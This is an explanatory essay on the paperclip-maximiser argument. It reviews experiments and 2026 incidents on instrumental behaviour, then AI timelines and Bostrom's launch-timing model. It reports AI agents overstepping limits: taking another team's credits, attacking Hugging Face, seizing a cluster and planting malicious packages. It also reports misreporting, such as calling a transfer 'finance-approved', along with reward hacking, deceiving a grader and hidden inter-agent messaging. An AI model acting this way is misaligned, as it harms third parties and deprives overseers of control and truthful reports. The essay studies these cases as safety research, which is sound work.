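In February 2025 Yufei He and colleagues published *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer*, a study of whether reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Their test, InstrumentalEval, has 76 written scenarios that invite a model to avoid shutdown, copy itself, hack a system, escape monitoring or deceive people. The model only writes a reply to each one, so the test measures which plans it will describe but not whether it would carry them out.

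In *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, Hoscilowicz (2026) ran the test on six versions of Qwen3, a family of open models, and added one of two short notes to each prompt. The first note encouraged the model to put its objective first and preserve its ability to act. The second forbade deception, resistance to shutdown, self-replication and similar behaviour. Another language model, GPT-5.2, then judged whether each reply proposed or endorsed such behaviour, and the table gives the share that did.

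| Qwen3 version | With the encouraging note | With the forbidding note |
|---|---|---|
| Small, base | 66% | 24% |
| Small, instruction-trained | 72% | 4% |
| Small, reasoning | 82% | 10% |
| Large, base | 60% | 25% |
| Large, instruction-trained | 82% | 3% |
| Large, reasoning | 73% | 4% |

Both notes influence the model's behaviour, so neither column gives its ordinary rate. The gap between them is still striking, since a final goal in Bostrom's sense would not disappear when a sentence is added to the end of a prompt. But the second note forbids almost exactly what the test looks for, and a model with bad intentions could easily obey it while keeping those intentions.

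The base models' results are the most informative. These models were trained to predict text but not to follow instructions, and they still showed the behaviour most of the time when given the encouraging note. That looks more like imitation of human writing than ambition. Hoscilowicz warns against inferring intentions from such replies or reading much into small differences. The gap between 4% and 3% for the two instruction-trained models amounts to about one scenario.

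If a short note can suppress the behaviour, another can bring it out, so Hoscilowicz suggests that the main danger from open models might be people misusing them rather than models escaping control. Caplan has a similar worry about machines that somebody makes dangerous on purpose.

### When the honest route is closed

Tests that let models act are better than tests that only have them write about acting, but the early results were hard to interpret. In 2025 Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues reported that models working on simple maths problems often sabotaged an attempt to shut them down. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda then found that unclear instructions could explain much of this. When a model is told both to finish its work and to allow a shutdown, it may be unclear which instruction takes priority.

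Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, tried to remove such doubts. They gave ten models seven jobs that a company might give a remote assistant. In one, the agent has to keep a cloud service running although its team is short of credits. It can scale the service down and ask for an extension, or it can use a shortcut and take another team's credits without the required approval. In another, it has to submit some analyses before the company retires the machine it works on, and it can gain time by interfering with the shutdown controls. The agent learns about the rules and the shortcut from files on the computer, and the prompt doesn't mention the shortcut.

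Each model ran all eight versions of each job three times, for a total of 1,680 runs. The agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it.

The rate was low, but it varied in a way that fits the theory. When the rules forbade the shortcut and the official route worked, agents took the shortcut in 4 of 210 runs. When the official route was closed, they took it in 37 of 210. Telling them that success was critical made no difference. When the rules allowed the shortcut, agents used it 7.6 percentage points more often if it helped with the job than if it didn't. Usefulness mattered more than dramatic language, which counts against the view that models only act out stories.

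In 83 of the 86 cases, the logs supported the charge that the agent knew what it was doing, or at least had the information in front of it. In 74 of those the agent had tried the official route first, and in 69 it had opened a document that set out the limits. GLM-5.1 was 500 credits short, moved 500 credits from another team, and noted that the finance department would sort it out later. GPT-5.5 met the same obstacle, reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished. A few agents also misdescribed what they had done. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, called one unauthorised transfer "finance-approved".

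This is evidence for a modest form of premise 4, since some agents will take resources that aren't theirs when they can't finish a job otherwise. It doesn't show that they seek resources in general. GLM-5.1 took exactly what it was short of, whereas a paperclip maximiser could have used every credit in the company. Simple measures also reduced the behaviour. In a follow-up with the Gemini models, 13 of 18 runs with a closed route ended in the shortcut. A reminder of the policy cut that to 4, as did an approved way of reporting the problem. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence that any model was planning strategically against its users.

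### Do agents hold on to their goals?

Nobody could persuade a paperclip maximiser to stop making paperclips. In *Technical Report*, a study of what they call goal drift, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) measured how easily emails and news articles could lead an agent to abandon the goal in its instructions.

Each agent managed a simulated investment fund. Its goal might be to minimise the emissions of the companies it invested in. It then received complaints from clients and colleagues who wanted more profit, and read about the success of rival funds, but nobody directly told it to change its goal. The drift score was the share of the budget that the agent invested in line with its goal when left alone, minus the share it invested that way under pressure. A fall from 80% to 60% gives a score of 0.2.

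All four models drifted from their assigned goals. When they were instructed only to keep emissions low, scores after 30 simulated quarters ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. When they were instructed to make a profit and received emails arguing for lower emissions, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93, and the two stronger models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted furthest. Emails caused the most drift when they appealed to the agent's training to be helpful, for example by describing what pension funds needed. Telling the agent that the assigned goal was its "one and only goal" greatly reduced drift.

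A second experiment tested whether an instrumental goal can turn into a final one. The agent first had to make money so that it could cut emissions later. GPT-4o mini often failed to switch back to the emissions goal after 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet switched back almost perfectly even after 64 quarters, when it had more than 90,000 tokens (word fragments) of its own history to read. Agents that failed were more likely to hold on to old investments than to make new ones of the wrong kind.

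To find out why the agent drifted, the researchers replaced its earlier replies with nonsense and checked whether it would keep producing nonsense. The models that had drifted most also tended to copy the nonsense most, which suggests that they drifted because they were repeating their own past behaviour. Most of these correlations were not statistically significant, so the explanation is tentative.

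An agent that keeps pursuing profit because its history is full of profit-seeking isn't defending a goal. Still, the results are less reassuring than the word "drift" implies. All four models date from 2024, and the best of them did so well in the second experiment that Arike and colleagues advised against using their simulation on newer models. If stronger models follow their instructions more consistently, they behave more like the single-minded agents of the theory, though people have chosen their goals.

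Training can also give a model habits that nobody intended. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, describes language models trained in four environments with deliberate loopholes. The models learned to act safely only in situations that looked like tests, to overstate their confidence in their answers, to copy text to score well with an automatic grader, and to alter a score they had access to. Their ordinary performance often stayed the same or improved, so measuring it alone would not have revealed the problem.

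The robot arm that flipped its brick had also found a loophole, but these habits carried over, to a limited extent, to some other situations. They also spread to new models trained on the first model's output. In several cases they were harder to remove when a model had learned them through reinforcement learning than when it had learned them by imitation. These results partly support premise 3, but the researchers put the loopholes there themselves, so the experiment can't show how common such flaws are in commercial training.

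### A wrong goal or a hot mess?

A machine can fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal, as the paperclip maximiser does, or by behaving inconsistently. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked which kind of failure becomes more common as models grow more capable and their tasks get harder.

They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 7 has a squared error of 9, all of it from bias. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half also has an average squared error of 9, but its answers average 10, so all of its error is variance. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance, which is 0 for the first model and 1 for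 the second. A model that alternates between 10 and 4 would score one half. (For multiple-choice questions the researchers used a version of this based on probabilities.)

The researchers put the same questions to each model at least 30 times. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3. The tasks included science questions, programming problems and questions about how an AI should behave. In every case, errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Models take longer on harder questions, which could explain the result, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate as the short ones, but their errors varied more.

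The effect of size was less clear. On easy questions, larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent than those of smaller ones. On the hardest questions, their errors were at least as scattered, although this trend was noisy. In an artificial task, networks learned to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks made smaller errors of both kinds, but bias (consistent error) shrank faster than variance (scattered error), meaning that they learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

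Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. That would weaken the paperclip argument, but the evidence has several gaps. The largest model in the size comparison had 32 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Averaging several attempts reduced variance, and developers have good reason to look for other ways to make agents more reliable. The tasks also had right answers, and the researchers saw no serious flaw in the training rewards. They expect bias to become dominant as models improve if training rewards the wrong thing, which is how Bostrom's version of the story begins.

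An AI system can also give inconsistent answers while pursuing a consistent goal, just as a student who guesses differently each time she meets a hard question still wants to pass the exam. In July 2026, several hundred AI agents tried one scheme after another, got in each other's way and mostly failed, but nearly all of them had the same goal.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. Each agent had to retrieve a hidden piece of data, known as a flag, by exploiting one particular weakness in a program. In perhaps 30 to 40% of the programs, the task was impossible because the weakness didn't give access to the flag.

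OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 found a way to leave each other messages, and about 700 went on to take part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran their own code on its servers and copied some private data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that agents later gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this, with some help from the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

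The agents were trying to pass the test, and within hours they had worked out the correct flags by a method that broke the rules. But they had read the paper that describes the test, and they believed that a grader would also check how they had found the flags. They therefore set out to learn how the grader worked and to deceive it, hoping that Hugging Face's servers held useful information. METR examined 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour and found that 97 were interested in the grader, 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 in credentials or shared infrastructure more generally. Only 21 gave helping the other agents as a reason. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how an agent had found its flag, so this work did not improve their scores.

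This comes closer to what Omohundro predicted than anything else observed so far. OpenAI reports that some of the agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and began to pursue access, information and credentials because these might be useful to the group. Nobody had asked them to collect passwords or take over servers. Many knew they had exceeded their instructions. One acknowledged this and then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

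Other behaviour doesn't fit the idea of a machine with a single goal. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing so that the rest could learn something. In one experiment, an agent agreed to risk breaking its own task beyond repair, which the others called "permadeath". An agent that cared only about its own flag would have let another take the risk, but METR noticed no free-riding of that kind. OpenAI thinks the unauthorised communication grew out of training in which agents had learned to work together. That training may also explain why they made sacrifices for each other. This isn't reassuring, because agents that make such sacrifices are more capable as a group than selfish ones.

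The agents were also easily swayed by one another. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but went ahead when another agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. When one agent proposed emailing a researcher to ask for access to a dataset, another vetoed the idea as manipulative, and the first obeyed. Some agents withdrew because they thought the attack was wrong, but METR found that such scruples rarely changed what the agents did. Only between three and six considered alerting a human, and none did.

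OpenAI blamed four patterns: cheating to obtain a reward, persistence with tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and a readiness to adopt other agents' goals. Of the tasks the agents discussed, 93% were among 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI also found that elaborate cheating had become more common during one of the research model's training runs, and that training had reinforced it. So the process that researchers set up on purpose for the ICML paper had also occurred by accident at OpenAI.

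METR's findings about motives are preliminary. Its team spent six days at OpenAI and had far too much material to read, so it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it. Copies of that model had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the model had slanted its account. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse.

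### Four break-ins by Claude

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during security exercises. Each model was instructed to find a flag on a fictional company's machine and told that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had given it access.

The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which decided to plant malicious code in a public software repository. It needed an account, which required an email address, which in turn required a phone number. To buy a number, the model looked for cryptocurrency and tried to use payment credentials. It eventually found another way to register, and 15 outside systems installed its package. One of them leaked a password, which the model used to enter a security company's database.

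The model's search for money is a good example of an instrumental goal, since its only instruction was to find a flag. But the money was to pay for one phone number, and the model stopped looking when it found a free route. It showed no sign of seeking money for later use.

Anthropic disclosed three of the cases in July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). At the time, it regarded them as closer to operational failures because the models had kept writing that they were in a simulation, but it later decided that it had taken those statements too much at face value. When Anthropic showed the evidence piece by piece to fresh copies of Mythos 5, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly reached that conclusion in about 1% of its steps. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model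 interpreted the evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue.

Anthropic also edited the record of the incident and let the model carry on from there. Hints that the target was real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention the possibility, but hardly changed what it did. Telling it plainly that the machine was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, but in 22% of runs it then looked for a simulated way to upload it. A reminder to stay within the limits of the exercise stopped it 90% of the time if it came right before the next step, but only 40% of the time if it came three steps earlier.

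That last result is hard to reconcile with a final goal that the system protects. A paperclip maximiser would either ignore the reminder or pretend to obey it while being watched. Mythos 5 obeyed and then lapsed, as if carried along by its own recent activity, which Anthropic calls a "momentum effect".

The other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, because it had the same name as the fictional target. It attacked far less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. An internal research model stopped as soon as it realised that its surroundings were real, but it usually carried on when Anthropic reran that moment, so the good outcome may have been luck. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 showed almost the opposite of single-minded pursuit of a goal, since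 it broke into other people's systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless in pursuing a task. It found no goals beyond the task, no cooperation between agents and no attempt to evade oversight. A search of about 481 million records found no other case as serious. Anthropic was assessing its own models, but it has also given METR access for an independent investigation.

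### Two readings

People who accept the paperclip argument see agents that sought access, credentials and money to complete a task, in many cases knowing that they shouldn't. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a Planned Obsolescence post by one of the people who investigated the attack for METR, calls it a major warning shot and perhaps the last one. Nobody had given the agents a hostile goal. They were trying to pass a test, which has about as little value to humanity as making a paperclip. Their persistence also recalls Bostrom's machine that keeps recounting its million paperclips. The agents had the correct flags within hours but kept working for days because they couldn't be sure that the flags would count.

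Sceptics can answer that the set-ups made the incidents likely. The companies told the models to attack something, switched off the usual safeguards and, in OpenAI's case, gave many of them tasks with no solution. OpenAI found that its models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same test when they ran with the public ChatGPT's software and instructions. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, a post for the security company Sophos, McKerchar treats both companies' incidents as containment failures that ordinary security practice could have prevented.

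He is probably right about prevention, but he was writing the day after Anthropic's first disclosure, before the company changed its mind about what Mythos 5 had believed. Not every incident began with a faulty barrier. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access and still took unauthorised actions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens of other cases across all the major AI companies.

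Another sceptical explanation is that the agents may have been playing a part they had learned from human writing. They called themselves a "swarm" and a "collective", and greeted the discovery of one another like characters in a film. This makes no difference to Hugging Face, since a model that breaks in while playing a role has still broken in. But it matters for predicting what models will do, because a role depends on the situation and on training. Developers can therefore hope to change it, whereas a machine with a stable final goal would try to stop them.

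Recklessness without a lasting goal fits the most evidence, including the closed routes, the impossible tasks and the reminders that wore off. Part of the paperclip argument still holds under this explanation, because a reckless agent with a limited task can take what it needs from other people. Nobody has observed the behaviour described in premise 5, where an agent keeps gathering resources after they have stopped being useful for its task.

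These systems could hardly have revealed such a goal, because their goals came from a prompt and each run was short. A company could give a future system an open-ended goal and let it run for years, or train it in a way that makes its goals more stable. None of the agents had a realistic chance of overpowering humanity either, so their behaviour can't show what a machine would do with that chance.

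Better results from newer models are also hard to interpret because the models may recognise that they are being tested. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation, Mythos 5 committed a severely harmful act about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. But the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear signs that a model suspected a test in only 11 of their 1,680 runs, but they could not count suspicions that a model did not express. A superintelligence would presumably recognise tests far more reliably, and researchers can't build a test in which it could really take over the world.

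## Why a risk thought to be distant was treated as urgent

None of the agents in the 2026 incidents could have taken over the world, and in 2003 nobody had built anything like them. Even so, Bostrom and Yudkowsky thought people should start work on the problem straight away.

A danger can be serious without being imminent. Its seriousness depends on how likely it is and how much harm it would do, but how soon people need to act also depends on how long they need to prepare. If an asteroid were due to hit the Earth in 2070 and engineers needed forty years to build something to deflect it, they would have to start by 2030.

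### Reasons for starting early

In 2003, Bostrom accepted that superintelligence might be much more than a few decades away, but he saw "no good ground for assigning a negligible probability" to its arrival within the lifetime of some people then alive. Because the consequences would be enormous, he thought the prospect deserved serious thought even from someone who considered it unlikely to happen soon.

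Tegmark put more weight on how long the safety research might take. In Discover's *We Aren't Sure If (Or When) Artificial Intelligence Will Surpass the Human*, he said it could take at least three decades to work out how to control such a machine and give it suitable goals. He argued that if an alien fleet were due in thirty years, people would already be preparing for it. Bostrom was less specific about the time needed. *The AI Revolution* (Urban, 2015), a popular essay that brought these ideas to many readers, opened with Bostrom's remark that this may be "an extremely difficult problem with an unknown time to solve it".

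A simple calculation shows how delaying research could increase the risk. Suppose that superintelligence is equally likely to arrive in any year of the next hundred, and that learning to control it takes thirty years. If research starts now, there is a 30% chance that superintelligence arrives first. If research starts in ten years, the chance is 40%. This assumes that nobody can shorten the thirty years by hiring more people or getting AI to help, which may well be wrong.

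The remaining reason is that nobody could correct a fatal mistake. In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark pointed out that people invented the fire extinguisher after fire and the seat belt after the car. That way of learning works only if people survive the early accidents. MIRI similarly argues that some problems will not show up in weaker systems, so developers will have to solve them on the "first critical try". This reason depends on premise 6, because people could still correct a machine that was unable to overpower them.

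### A worked example

Suppose superintelligence has a 10% chance of arriving within thirty years and, if nobody prepares, it then has a 10% chance of killing everyone. The chance of both is 1%. Multiplying that by the 8 billion people alive gives an expected 80 million deaths.

Suppose a research programme costing $10 billion would cut the second chance from 10% to 9%. Expected deaths would fall to 72 million, so the programme would save 8 million lives on average, at $1,250 each. US government agencies typically value preventing one death at more than $10 million.

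These numbers are invented, but they show that the argument can hold even if superintelligence is unlikely or distant. If both chances were only 1%, and the programme still cut the second by a tenth, saving each life would cost $125,000. If a life is valued at $10 million, the programme would remain worthwhile as long as it lowered the overall risk by at least 1 in 8 million. The estimate of how much the research would help is the weakest, because nobody has good evidence for it.

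### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who had taught at Stanford and built AI systems at Google, made the best-known objection while chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. In *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains*, he compared worrying about evil superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and added, "We haven't even landed on the planet yet!" In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said that dangerous AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away and that he didn't know how to work productively on something so distant.

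The case for spending money on the danger now is weaker if the danger is distant. If money in the bank grows by 3% a year, a life saved later is worth correspondingly less spending now. The 8 million lives in the example count as about 3.3 million if the danger is thirty years away, and saving each one costs about $3,000. If it is 300 years away, they count as about 1,100, and saving each one costs about $9 million. Many philosophers deny that a death matters less because it happens later, but people could still invest the money and let better-informed descendants spend it. Ng's argument is therefore good if he is right about the date.

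He had little reason to be confident about that and admitted he didn't know. AI also differs from overcrowding on Mars, which would happen slowly and in plain sight, and which nobody is spending billions of dollars to bring about. Stuart Russell suggested that a better comparison would be a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe.

Tegmark quoted Ng in *Life 3.0* and called his view the "techno-skeptic position" (Quotewise reproduces the passage). Ng still called fears of catastrophe "vastly overhyped" in the *Written Statement of Andrew Ng*, submitted to the US Senate's AI Insight Forum. He may be right about that, but "hundreds of years" now looks like a poor guess for when AI could match people at difficult intellectual work.

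### Pascal's mugging

If the stakes are large enough, the expected-value argument seems to work however small the probability. Yudkowsky named this problem "Pascal's mugging" in 2007, and Bostrom turned it into a dialogue two years later. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him many times over. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger raises the offer until it reaches 1,000 quadrillion happy days of life. Even a minute chance of payment then makes the deal look worthwhile, and Pascal gives in.

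Bostrom and Yudkowsky both helped to develop Pascal's mugging, one of the best objections to arguments like their own. The objection is aimed at arguments that multiply tiny probabilities by huge stakes, and Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that he rejected such reasoning as a reason to work on existential risk. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively, and the objection doesn't apply to a probability that high.

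Even if the risk is large, one person's donation or career may make only a tiny difference to it. That alone isn't a good reason to do nothing, since wearing a seat belt on a single journey also prevents very little expected harm. But crash statistics show roughly how much harm a seat belt prevents. There are no such statistics for AI safety, and people are bad at guessing small probabilities. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute asked people for the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% when they had to give a percentage, and about 1 in 15 million when they had to give odds.

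With guesses this poor, it may be unclear whether an action helps or harms. Large stakes are a reason to think hard about the problem, but they don't settle whether to hurry or wait. In 2003 Bostrom recommended haste as well as care, partly so that superintelligence would arrive before dangerous nanotechnology. In 2026 he published a formal model of when to launch a superintelligence.

### Preparing for an unknown technology

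Ng also argued that nobody could do useful work yet, an objection that does not depend on tiny probabilities. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) is the best-known reply. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that can do whatever a human mind can. Yudkowsky argued that people who plan to start work when AGI is near are waiting for a signal that will never come.

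Yudkowsky's title refers to a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students on their own reacted 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reacted only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky argues that a fire alarm is useful mainly because it lets people leave without looking foolish. He thinks signs of AGI would be more like smoke under a door, because somebody could always dispute them.

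He added that even the people closest to an invention often fail to see it coming. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939, Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw the first one. People further from the work know less and tend to judge how hard a problem is by the tools they have now.

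These examples are memorable partly because the experts were so wrong. People also commonly make the opposite mistake of predicting an advance too early. In 1965 Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could do. Yudkowsky conceded that people had also said "fifty years" when it really was fifty years, but he claimed that the two situations feel the same to the people in them. One of his readers compared this to rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1, where the expected wait before every roll, including the last, is twenty rolls.

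Yudkowsky also described asking a panel of leading researchers, who had agreed that AGI was far off, to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers. He concluded that most confident predictions of a long wait were not based on any model of progress. He probably went too far, since researchers' earlier forecasts for specific milestones were usually only slightly off, with six milestones predicted too early and six too late, according to Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*.

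Yudkowsky pointed to three existing research agendas that people could pursue in the meantime. He suggested that anybody who found them worthless spend two hours trying to think of something better before declaring the problem hopeless. The record of early work is mixed. MIRI spent years on the mathematics of idealised agents, and developers of language models use little of it. But in the same year as the essay, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train a system on human judgements of its behaviour. Companies later used it to turn language models into helpful chatbots, which also made the models much easier to sell. Ng was right that preparing for an unknown machine is difficult, but wrong if he meant that all early work would be wasted.

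Yudkowsky's prediction about the alarm was only partly right. People still dispute every sign, as he expected. But he also thought people would never be able to comfortably call AGI imminent before the end, and many now do. More than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies have signed a statement calling for an international effort to manage the speed of development, according to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*.

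### What the three have said about dates

Bostrom has usually given ranges and probabilities instead of a single year. In 1998 he made a case for expecting superhuman AI in the first third of the twenty-first century, but he later explained that he thought it less than 50% likely by 2033. His 2014 book gave human-level AI a fairly sizeable chance of arriving by the middle of the century. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) said that he "rarely makes concrete predictions". By 2025 he could not rule out superintelligence within a year or two.

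Yudkowsky has generally declined to give dates. In the 2017 essay he wrote that neither he nor anyone else could predict the timing. But he made a bet that year with Bryan Caplan, who paid him $100. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 2030. The bet is weak evidence of what he expected, since he joked that he was exploiting Caplan's habit of winning bets to save the world.

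His institute, MIRI, has been more forthcoming. In 2025 it wrote that it would be uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and "moderately surprised" if such AI were still two decades away. Its *Why expect smarter-than-human AI to be developed any time soon?* adds that no observation or theory rules out superintelligence in the next year, but stresses how uncertain the timing is.

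Tegmark's *Life 3.0* treated the date as an open question. The book gave median expert estimates of about 2055 and 2047, according to expanding.mind's outline of it, also titled *Life 3.0*. In 2026 he said that most serious technical people he knew had stopped talking in terms of decades. That October he told the science communicator Brian Keating that superintelligent AI would be like a new species, according to InternetUA's *Надрозумний ШІ може стати новим видом, який витіснить людей із ролі головних* (2026). On 31 October, Zazoom Social News' *Max Tegmark lancia l’allarme sull’intelligenza artificiale* (2026) carried his warning, from an interview with the newspaper Corriere della Sera, that the technology is already out of control. He meant that the leaders of the AI race can't leave it, not that superintelligence already exists.

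Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Tegmark used to think that superintelligence was not imminent. None of them now says it is certain to come soon, but all three treat that as possible.

### What researchers expect

Other experts' estimates have moved less steadily. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which the median expert gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2040 to 2050. Katja Grace and colleagues later ran several larger surveys asking AI researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a group that expected this to happen much sooner, though most members were early in their careers and many were already worried about AI.

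| Survey | People asked | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | AI experts | 2040–2050 |
| 2016 | 352 AI researchers | about 2060 |
| 2022 | 738 AI researchers | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | 2047 |
| 2025 | Forecasters, mostly early-career | 2030 |

Forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded. In 2016 Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation. The forecast for a 50% chance was 44 years away for tasks and 121 years away for occupations. In 2023 the corresponding dates were 2047 and 2116. One of Yudkowsky's readers suggested that respondents asked about occupations gave later dates because they first had to date a series of increasingly difficult jobs, which pushed their final answer back.

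Researchers also take the risk of extinction more seriously than Ng's comparison suggests. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites the 2023 survey, in which the median researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The mean was 16.2%, because some gave much higher figures. People attending the event, a talk on existential risk at Harvard, gave an average of 50.5% before it began, but such an audience is not a random sample.

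The Forecasting Research Institute has repeatedly surveyed a panel of experts since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that they spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey. The institute first presented one result as a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030, but readers objected that the question had not asked for a probability. According to the corrected version, quoted in *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the average expert expects 23% of the panel to say in 2030 that a rapid scenario fits best.

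These answers predate the mathematical breakthroughs of late 2026, so researchers probably now expect such machines sooner. In November, *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported that some experts think superintelligence could arrive as early as 2027. But Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, believes that AGI could easily be more than a decade away, according to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, though he thinks there is already enough reason to prepare. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge similarly told Fortune (2025) that people would take seriously even a chance of aliens arriving by 2030.

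### Which parts depend on the date

The size of the stakes and the difficulty of undoing a fatal mistake don't depend on when superintelligence arrives, but the argument about research time does. When superintelligence seemed thirty or fifty years away, a slow research programme might have finished first. If superintelligence could arrive in two years, a programme that needs thirty can't finish in time unless AI speeds up the research or governments slow down AI. A shorter wait therefore turns the argument for starting research early into an argument for delaying AI.

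It also answers Ng's objection that the risk is distant, and it makes the work easier to plan, because researchers can now study systems that may resemble the dangerous ones. But arriving sooner does not make a machine more likely to have a worthless goal. Someone who rejected premise 3 or 5 in 2003 can still reject it today, even if they expect superintelligence next year.

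## What Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Tegmark ask for

Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Tegmark all believe that a superintelligence could kill everyone and that it may arrive soon, but they disagree about what to do. Bostrom leans towards building it fairly quickly, with a short pause near the end. Yudkowsky wants governments to stop the work everywhere, by force if necessary. Tegmark wants to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, and to develop more limited AI in the meantime.

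### A risky operation

Bostrom's 2003 paper already favoured building superintelligence with great care and as soon as possible, so his position has changed less than people sometimes suppose. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he tried to calculate how soon superintelligence should be built.

Opponents of superintelligence often compare building it to Russian roulette. Bostrom compares it instead to surgery for severe heart disease. The patient may die on the operating table, but the disease will kill him if he refuses the operation, and he will gain many healthy years if it succeeds. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will eventually die too unless medicine improves enormously. Yudkowsky and Soares say that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies, and Bostrom answers that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it.

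His simplest model compares launching a superintelligence today with never launching one. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, Bostrom assumes, new medicine could keep everybody's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. People would then live for another 1,400 years on average (1 divided by 0.0007). Let x be the chance that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching raises life expectancy if

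(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever x is below about 97%. Even with a 90% chance of extinction, people would have 140 years left on average, more than three times what they have now.

The result depends heavily on the cure for ageing. If a superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. It would rise to 67% if life after the launch were also twice as good.

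### How long to wait

Nobody has to choose between now and never. Waiting gives researchers time to make the launch safer, but people go on dying while they work. In Bostrom's next model, about one person in forty dies each year before the launch, and research cuts the risk of catastrophe by a fixed percentage each year. If the launch happens after t years, the average person can expect to live for

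40 × (1 − e<sup>−t/40</sup>) + e<sup>−t/40</sup> × (1 − risk after t years) × 1,400

more years. The first part is the time people live before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until the launch, times the chance that it goes well, times the 1,400 years that follow.

Bostrom's formula for the best launch date gives these waiting times:

| Risk if launched today | Research cuts risk by 1% a year | By 10% a year | By 50% a year |
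|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | launch now | 9 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 26 years | 15 years | 4.7 years |

The 50% row illustrates Bostrom's more general finding that long waits make sense only when research progresses at a moderate speed. If research makes little progress, waiting achieves little, so it is better to launch while most people are still alive to benefit. If research goes very fast, it soon makes the launch safe enough.

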